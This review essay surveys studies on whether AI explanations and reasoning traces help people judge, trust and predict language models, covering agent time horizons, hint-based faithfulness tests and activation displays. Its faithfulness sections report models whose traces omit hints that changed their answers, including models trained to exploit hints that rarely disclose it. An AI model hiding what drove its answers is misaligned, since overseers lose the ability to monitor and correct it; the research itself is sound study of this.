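The effect of an explanation on trust may also be brief. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) found in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* that the effect diminished once people had watched the robot over several trials, by which time people given no explanation trusted it just as much. Giving participants a second task while they supervised the robot revealed changes in trust that their survey answers missed. If that holds more widely, questionnaires are a poor way to measure how much a display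 affects a busy partner, and researchers would do better to record where the partner's attention goes.

Timing affects ratings as well. LeMasurier (2024) compared robots that explain a predicted problem in advance with robots that explain a failure afterward. People found the advance explanations easier to understand and more timely, and rated the robots that gave them more intelligent and trustworthy. An advance warning also gives a partner the chance to prevent the failure, which matters more than a higher rating if the partner acts on the warning.

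### Agents that work for hours

The machines in these experiments ran on small sets of rules or had few choices, and people worked with them for an hour or two at most. Language-model agents now take on much longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Length here means how long the task typically takes a skilled person.

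A report from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts this horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, while people's reading speed stays the same.

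A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent's record is, but longer tasks will usually leave longer records. Suppose the record of a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to read and reading time grows in proportion to task length. A partner with half an hour could read that record twice. The record of a 27-hour task would take 6 hours and 45 minutes to read, so in half an hour the partner would get through about 7% of it. If the agent works faster than a person, the partner has even less time to read before the next record arrives.

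The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This hardly affects the argument about reading, since at the current rate the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

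Partners can't ignore the record, because agents still often fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. When an agent fails, someone may have to find out where it went wrong, and a longer task gives them more places to look.

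What a partner learns from the record may also go out of date. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that older ideas about shared awareness assume the machine's way of deciding stays roughly the same, so each exchange can correct misunderstandings and bring the partners closer together. They say agents strain this assumption because they revise their plans as they work, so a partner who understood the plan at the start may not understand what the agent is doing an hour later. Agents also give fluent explanations even when little evidence supports them, and a model update, a new tool or a changed memory can make the "same" agent behave differently next time.

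Lou and colleagues did not run an experiment, but some of the experiments support parts of their argument. The Minecraft robot was a mild case of a machine that changes its rules midway, since players who relied on its tree had to learn a new one in each phase. Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line workers did worse after an update that changed where the machine made errors. Lou and colleagues also point out that an agent forms a model of its human partner, which affects what the agent does. The Minecraft robot displayed its guess about the player, and the experts who saw this guess built more slowly.

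We need studies of people who use agents to know how far these findings carry over. Sanchez and colleagues cite Brachman and colleagues (2025), who studied what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, and Petridis and colleagues (2026), who studied people's mental models for communicating long pieces of work to humans and to AI. Someone who hands an agent a long task usually doesn't have to react from second to second, as they would when building a house with a robot. They can read the plan before the agent starts and check its progress when they have time, more like the Overcooked players between rounds. Those players gained nothing measurable from seeing how their partner made decisions, but did better in one kitchen when they could change how it made them. This is slight evidence, from a very different task, that a plan people can edit is more useful than a log they can only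 read.

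## Does reading a language model's reasoning help people judge its answers?

Most people who use a language model ask a question, get an answer that may come with some reasoning, and decide whether to believe it. Six experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how the reasoning affects that decision. It usually makes people more willing to accept the model's answers, but the evidence that it helps them judge those answers better is more mixed. The two experiments that compared full reasoning traces with answers alone had opposite results.

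### The forms that users see

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared five ways of presenting an answer. One of their exam problems shows how the five differ. It asks for the value of

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2,

and offers four options, of which π²/4 − 2 is right. The trick is to pair each x with −x. The fractions 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1, so the integral equals that of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which a student can solve by integrating by parts twice.

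- Answer only: the user sees the chosen option and nothing else.
- Full trace: for this problem, the reasoning trace is about a page long and includes the trick, a second derivation to check that the trick applies, and both integrations by parts.
- Reasoning summary: a second model's summary has only a few sentences, and the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations" replaces both integrations by parts.
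- Post-hoc explanation: a model receives the problem and the answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer is correct. It gets the same instruction when the answer is wrong.
- Arguments for and against: a model receives the problem and the answer, with an instruction to argue both sides. For the integral, the case against consists of slips that a solver could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one of the integrals. The actual solution contained none of them.

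According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries rather than full traces. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the step that went wrong. The phrase "the necessary calculations" would have hidden a mistake in either integration by parts. A full trace lets a reader check the mathematics, even if it doesn't faithfully record how the model produced the answer.

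### Do traces only persuade?

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not easily solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each of the five forms went to a separate group of 25 people. Every participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

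The paper concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept the model's answers whether or not those are correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's own results for traces contradict both conclusions. The last column below adds d′, the measure of how well people tell right from wrong that Tatasciore and colleagues used for the Recommender, calculated here from the two acceptance rates.

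| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

Seeing reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change their acceptance of wrong answers. If the traces had merely persuaded people, acceptance of both would have risen.

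The rates for wrong answers match those calculated from two other figures in the paper, the share of answers each group accepted as correct and the share of those accepted answers that were wrong. The trace group accepted 64.5% of answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. Out of 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, the group therefore accepted 64.5 × 0.419, or about 27, of the wrong ones, which is 54%. The same calculation for people who saw only the answer gives 57.3 × 0.473, also about 27 out of 50. For people who saw arguments for and against, it gives 57.3 × 0.409 = 23.4 out of 50, or about 47%.

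Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with showing no explanation, but in their results the answer-only group had the highest false trust, at 47.3%.

Traces and two-sided arguments led to almost the same number of correct judgements, but people made different mistakes with each. Per 100 answers, people with traces accepted three to four more right answers than people with two-sided arguments, but also three to four more wrong ones. Two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good, as it would with medical advice. The criticism that explanations persuade people applies more to the one-sided post-hoc explanation, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points,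 although it raised acceptance of right ones by much more.

All of these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. The 95% confidence interval for the trace group's acceptance of wrong answers runs from 44% to 63%, so traces could have raised that rate by several points without the experiment detecting it. Showing arguments for and against an answer is promising but needs a larger test. In the paper's regressions, accuracy with these two-sided arguments was practically the same as with traces and significantly higher than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But in a simpler comparison in the same appendix, their advantage over the answer alone could be anywhere from −2.6 to 17 points. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% is not statistically significant either (p = 0.156). Only the one-sided explanation led to significantly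 more acceptance of wrong answers than two-sided arguments did.

Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the post-hoc explanations, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. A different model, which had played no part in reaching the answer, wrote the post-hoc explanations. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer more often than when they did not (87% of the time compared with 36%), but judged it correctly less often (56% compared with 67%).

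### Solving problems with the model's help

People also use language models for help with problems they can attempt themselves. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems in the style of the US law-school admission test, with a chatbot beside each problem. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, one also saw its full reasoning traces, and one saw summaries of the reasoning instead. The researchers chose problems that the models got right half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 5 out of 10.

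Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that either kind of reasoning would raise scores. But people who saw only the answers averaged 6.18, while those who also saw summaries averaged 6.11 and those who also saw full traces averaged 5.46. On a five-point scale, both kinds of reasoning raised trust by about the same small amount, from 3.61 to 3.80 with traces and to 3.83 with summaries.

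The clearest comparison is between summaries and answers alone, because GPT-5 produced both. Participants who saw summaries showed slightly higher trust but performed no better. They also took an average of 59 minutes, compared with 43 for those who saw only answers, though they spent part of the extra time on additional questions about the reasoning.

The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 does not reveal its full traces, so this group used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Both models got the same number of problems right, but one model's wrong answers may have sounded more convincing than the other's. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer and could respond without pressing it. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped because it gave people a chance to think first. That is plausible, but the button could also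 have lowered the score if some people got tired of a long trace and never looked at the answer. The drop, about half a standard deviation, is large enough to take seriously, but the study can't separate the effect of the trace from the effects of the model and the button.

The total score also can't show whether the full-trace group accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones. Copying the chatbot more often would move scores towards 5, and participants' descriptions of what they did fit that explanation. About 35% of the full-trace group used the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and then compared it with the chatbot's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

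No format helped people judge how well they were doing. People in each group thought they had solved about eight problems on average. The full-trace and answer-only groups gave practically identical estimates, but the full-trace group scored lower, so it overestimated its score by 2.4 problems, compared with 1.7 for the answer-only group. Within each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less. People were only about 5 to 7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

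Telling people to monitor their own thinking may not be enough to fix this. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others (correlation 0.18).

### Finding a flaw in the reasoning

A trace can help someone reject a wrong answer only if they notice where the reasoning goes wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether 50 students could find errors planted in solutions by GPT-5. The solutions came in six formats and averaged about four steps. Some contained a wrong calculation or a false premise, and others were sound. The table gives the share of students who liked each format best overall, how often students picked the step with the planted error, and how often they reported an error in a sound solution.

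| Format | Liked best | Errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority vote among several traces | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences diverge from what helps them verify reasoning. That warning is probably right, but it overstates the results. The most popular format beat the plain trace by only 13 votes to 11. Splitting the task into smaller problems was as popular as the plain trace and nearly as good for locating errors, so extra structure isn't always harmful. Students also rated the plain trace as the easiest to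 understand and the one they would rely on most, and these ratings matched their performance.

The percentages are consistent with about 20 judgements per format, for example 21 of 22 errors located with the plain trace and 12 of 21 with the plan. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But each student looked for errors in only one problem, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot in some formats than in others. The differences in false alarms probably amount to two or three responses.

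These results show that people can find errors in short reasoning when asked to look. They do less well on questions without a clear right answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one case in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound explanations and removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers also varied whether the model's verdict matched the label in the set of moral scenarios.

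| Explanation | Reported an error when the verdict matched | Reported an error when it did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice. Averaged over both verdicts, people caught 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. A contradiction is visible in the text, but readers can notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. Lim and colleagues did not plant any missing steps, so their students' high scores may not apply to them. The difficulty of noticing missing steps is also a concern for reasoning summaries, which leave steps out by design.

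When the verdict didn't match the label, people reported more errors in every kind of explanation, including the sound ones. The gap between contradictory and sound explanations hardly changed, at 51 points with a matching verdict and 55 without, while the gap for missing steps shrank slightly from 27 points to 21. These verdicts apparently made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by the answer, although the reasoning is shown to help them judge the answer. This may be reasonable, since someone who is sure that a conclusion is wrong has good grounds to suspect an error somewhere. But it means people look least carefully at the reasoning behind answers they already agree with, where they could learn something they don't expect.

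Using another model to find missing steps does not solve the problem. Park and colleagues gave six models the same task, and the models found between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. When the researchers prompted a model to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90% of them but also flagged problems in half of the sound explanations.

### How confident the reasoning sounds

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, hedging some with words such as "might" and "perhaps" and making others confident with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". People reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and trust in the model barely changed.

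The paper describes this drop as confident language suppressing error detection, but part of it may be a fall in false alarms, which would be an improvement. The three rates appear to include the sound explanations, because they are well below the 58% average for the three types of flaw. The effect was strongest for missing steps, so confident language probably did make people miss some real flaws, but the overall rates don't show how many.

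Explicit statements of confidence or doubt had a larger effect on which answers people accepted. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, along with an answer and a short rationale for every question. Some rationales ended with a confident statement, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with an expression of doubt, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of the answers with a confident statement, 91% with neither and 84% with an expression of doubt. The statements didn't indicate whether a rationale was correct, because the researchers attached them equally often to correct and flawed rationales.

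Trust rose and fell with the explicit statements in Sun's experiment but did not change with the wording in Park's. One likely reason is that Sun's participants each saw all three kinds of statement and could compare them, whereas Park's each saw a single explanation. Another is that a whole sentence about certainty is harder to miss than the word "definitely".

In the same experiment, people accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. This shows that they read and responded to the reasoning, but not that they judged the answers better. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer is correctly no in both versions, but the flawed reasoning places Miami in California. A careful reader who rejected that answer because of its reasoning would have made a mistake.

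According to the discussion section, flawed rationales also reduced trust more than showing no rationale would. The experiment cannot support this claim because it had no condition without a rationale. It compared rationales that appeared immediately, after a delay or at the press of a button, and found no significant difference between the three. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so this null result is weak evidence that timing doesn't matter.

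### Why full traces helped in one experiment and hurt in another

Full traces raised the share of correct judgements by about 7 percentage points in Palod and colleagues' experiment but lowered the share of problems solved by about 7 points in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. The tasks, models and displays all differed, so the results could differ for many reasons. One plausible reason is that one group of participants already knew more than the other, so the traces had more room to worsen their performance.

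Palod and colleagues' participants did only slightly better than a coin toss when they saw only the answer, so almost any relevant text could help them. Fernandes and colleagues' participants could often beat the model, and a long trace may have replaced reasoning they would otherwise have done themselves. Palod and colleagues' breakdown by familiarity fits this explanation. On problems that people said they could not solve, those who saw traces judged 59% of the answers correctly, against 47% for those who saw only the answer. On problems where people said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw traces did worse, at 64% against 80%. But the second comparison rests on few judgements, and people who saw summaries did almost as well on those problems as people who saw only the answer.

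Better evidence comes from an experiment that controlled what people knew. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the right decision than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them the model did not have this rating. Participants decided on each candidate before seeing the model's recommendation, then made a final decision, and earned money for each one they got right.

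The extra rating improved accuracy in all three groups, but it helped people less if they saw the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw one paragraph of it and 15.0 for those who saw a longer version. People should have relied on the model less in the second half, and they did, but those who saw reasoning still agreed with it on about 81% or 82% of the later candidates, compared with 77% for those who saw none.

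The loss of 3.2 points over 20 candidates was small, less than one extra mistake per person. Part of it may come from a higher starting point, because the reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the model was usually a good idea. Still, a persuasive display did some harm even to people who had committed to their own answer beforehand and knew exactly what the model was missing, and many users will have neither advantage.

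These participants also read reasoning that a model had rewritten, because the original trace was too long to use. The researchers asked the model for three reasons supporting the final decision in the longer version, and for a "clear and unambiguous" decision in the shorter one. Both versions therefore resemble the one-sided explanations that led Palod and colleagues' participants to accept wrong answers most often. A trace that kept the model's doubts and false starts might have left people more willing to use their own knowledge.

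## Is the visible reasoning what actually drove the machine?

An unfaithful trace can still help someone check an answer, but a teammate who wants to predict what the machine will do next needs to know what its answers depend on. The trace may leave that out, and a reader may misunderstand a trace that includes it.

Researchers usually look for causes by changing something and seeing whether the output changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's model Gemma explained a short program. Gemma wrote that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The function actually adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9, so it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".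 The names evidently caused the error, which would be very hard to tell from the wrong answer alone.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

In the best-known faithfulness test, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. One hint was that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. The researchers kept the cases in which the hint appeared to have changed the model's answer, then used another model to check whether the reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

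If a trace argues for the hinted answer using only the subject matter, it omits the hint, without which the model would have answered differently. The test can't show whether the rest of the trace is accurate, because the researchers know only the cause they planted.

Newer models mostly acknowledge hints more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 10,276 cases, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of their reasoning traces, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, against 74.8% for the older R1, and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B. Two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, but model size had almost no relationship with the rate, so the improvement probably doesn't come from size alone.

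The scores depend heavily on the judging method. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched the traces for keywords such as "professor said", counted any match as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the remaining traces to three AI judges.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
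|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Presumably many traces mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. Someone reading such a trace would learn that the model had received the hint, but not how much the hint affected its answer. Even so, the mention could help them decide whether to double-check the answer.

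Some answers would also have moved to the hinted option by chance, and leaving out a hint that had no effect doesn't make a trace unfaithful. Young's sixth hint roughly shows how often this happens. It only reordered the options so that the target came first, and 186 answers moved to the target. With the hint about an earlier conversation, 650 moved. If 186 of those would have moved anyway, a perfectly faithful set of traces would score about 71% on that hint. Chance could therefore explain some, but less than half, of the shortfall from 100% to 35.5%.

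R1's score of 74.8% is also nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found for a model of the same name. As possible reasons, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition. A single percentage from a hint test is therefore a poor guide to how far a user can rely on a model's traces. Comparing models under the same hints and judge is more informative.

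### What laboratories show their users

Young also searched separately for keywords in the traces and in the final answers. On average, about 88% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing in the answer what they had acknowledged in the trace. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and usually give only reasons based on the subject matter. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses most of the evidence that a hint was involved.

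Users of open-weight models can read the whole trace, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries for their newest models. These might drop the remark about the professor as a minor detail. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the trace omitted it or the summariser removed it. Hint tests on these models therefore measure the summariser as well as the model.

Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted in Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*). Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less useful as models stop following hints. That is a real problem, but hints still changed between 20% and 45% of each model's answers in Young's study. Newer Claude models also still follow some hints, though less often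 than older ones did.

### When a model needs its trace

*Reasoning for No Reason* points out that a model can copy a hinted letter without any reasoning. It may be much harder for the model to leave out reasoning it needs. If the hint were a long multiplication whose result identified an option, the model would probably have to write down intermediate results, which a reader could see. By this argument, hint tests make traces look worse than they are on hard problems, where people most need help.

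Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can be very useful for spotting misbehaviour even if they don't fully match the model's internal computation. But he also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used the hints more, yet their traces showed this less than 2% of the time. So traces may be informative about difficult calculations and still omit easy shortcuts.

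Researchers can test whether a model uses its trace by editing the text and letting the model continue. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had already solved. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

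- They added a step written by another model.
- They paraphrased the whole trace up to that point.
- They inserted random characters.
- They inserted a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- They added an incorrect step.
- They added a false mathematical fact.
- They inserted the start of a trace about something else.

The model then continued each edited trace eight times. The researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. In most conditions the models were almost perfectly robust, although early edits did more damage than late ones and smaller models recovered less often.

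The models reach the same answer even after someone has spoiled their reasoning, but much of the recovery happens in the traces themselves. After an interruption, models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" and then corrected themselves, and some traces grew to more than three times their normal length. Paraphrasing preserved the content but removed many of these expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell. This is fairly good evidence that the models use what they write, including phrases that a reader would skip.

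The models may be less robust to errors than these results suggest, because some of the planted errors may not have been errors. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. In the paper's example of an incorrect step, the new number is 500 plus the original, which equals 12 less than nine times the original. This step restates the problem correctly, since placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number adds 500.

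A mistake in the middle of a trace is not enough reason to reject the answer, because the model may have corrected it later. The reader has to check for a correction, which is more work than finding the mistake.

### Misreading the steps

Even if the text shapes the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They treated each sentence of a trace as a step. To check whether a later step causally depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier step, kept all the other text before the later one, and had the model write the later step again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted step. They removed randomness from the models' output so that only the deletion could change the later step.

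The study used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 simple school mathematics problems. Each question showed the trace up to a highlighted target step and marked four earlier steps as options. Participants had to pick the only one whose deletion would change the target step. They also saw how the target step would begin if that step were deleted.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). People were right 38% of the time with R1's traces and 21% of the time with Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

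One question shows why people did so badly. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option states the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, and would seem the obvious source to most readers. The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started to plan what to find first instead of stating the sprint length.

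Levy and colleagues conclude that readers' interpretation of the trace differs from how the model uses it. Their result supports this if "uses" refers to how a sentence affects what the model writes next, but it is weaker evidence that people misunderstand why the model gave its answer. Deleting the sentence about breaking the problem down changes what the model writes next, but the model may still calculate 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a few lines later.

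In another question, the target step divides 16 by 4. Deleting the correct option makes the model calculate 25% of 16 instead, which is the same calculation in another form. The definition also misses facts that appear more than once. The problem mentions the 60 metres, so deleting the sentence that repeats it changes nothing, even though the model needs that number. A reader who chose that sentence correctly identified what the solution requires, but misjudged the effect of deleting it.

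A more useful test for teams would be to ask people which step, if changed, would change the final answer. A partner needs to know roughly this before correcting a machine's reasoning. Levy and colleagues' results suggest people would find this difficult too, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

### Predicting a machine from its explanation

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If a model's explanation gives a patient's chest pain as the main reason for a heart disease diagnosis, an observer can guess the model's diagnosis for a similar patient without the pain. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer to a question that differs in at most two details, both with and without the explanation.

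If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it, then the score is

(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A predictor that went from 70% to 79% would score 30%, because it gained 9 of the 30 points available.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%, or accuracy gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

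Much of this help, however, doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. This small drop is evidence that a model's explanations can contain information about the model that outsiders can't easily infer. But around nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model would also have given, which may help simply because the models process these questions in similar ways.

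Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The stated principle sounds reasonable, but it would lead almost anyone to predict that the model would stay on course again.

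AI models made the predictions in all of these tests. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. In one pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up was whether it could outrun a sports car.

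Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but a gain of two percentage points could easily be chance, and participants also had more time to think before the second prediction. The increase in confidence was much larger and clearer, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up question.

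AI judges gained far more from the explanations, about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. Part of the gain may come from judges that declined to guess without an explanation but guessed with one. The judges also agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance for yes-or-no questions. Mayne and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that explanations contain useful information, but weak evidence that people can use it.

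Another option is to ask the model whether a particular change would alter its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured results of thousands of such changes, and the models became substantially better at predicting their own behaviour, including on types of prompt not seen in training. Training models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour had mixed results. This suggests that a specific question may get a more reliable answer than a general "why?", although the researchers did not test this with human partners.

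### Showing people the model's activations

If the visible reasoning is unreliable, a display could instead draw on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Most such tools are for specialists. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces that let people inspect or change a model's internals, and only three of them are for ordinary users.

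*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested one such display with people who were designing an emotional-support chatbot by writing its instructions. The display showed the chatbot's personality as predicted from the model's activations. People misjudged 11 of 15 traits, meaning that their expectations differed from the activation readings. The display increased trust but did not change how people revised their designs.

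A later experiment had better results. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, showed people scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). To find the direction v that represents a trait, the researchers took the model's average activations when it displayed the trait and subtracted the average when it displayed the opposite. If a is the activation at the end of the user's latest message, then the score is

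s = (a · v)/‖v‖²,

which measures how far the current state lies along that direction. The display can show this before the model starts to reply.

The 246 participants predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, talked to it for a limited time and evaluated how it had behaved. Those who saw the scores did better by about a third of a standard deviation and were less overconfident. A display that updated during the conversation worked better than a static one. These results are encouraging because explanations in words had made Hong and Roth's participants more confident but barely more accurate.

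The scores closely tracked the level of a trait requested in the chatbot's instructions. That is good evidence that they measure a trait the model has been told to display, but weaker evidence that they measure one that develops gradually over a long conversation. They also describe the chatbot's general manner rather than why it gave a particular answer.

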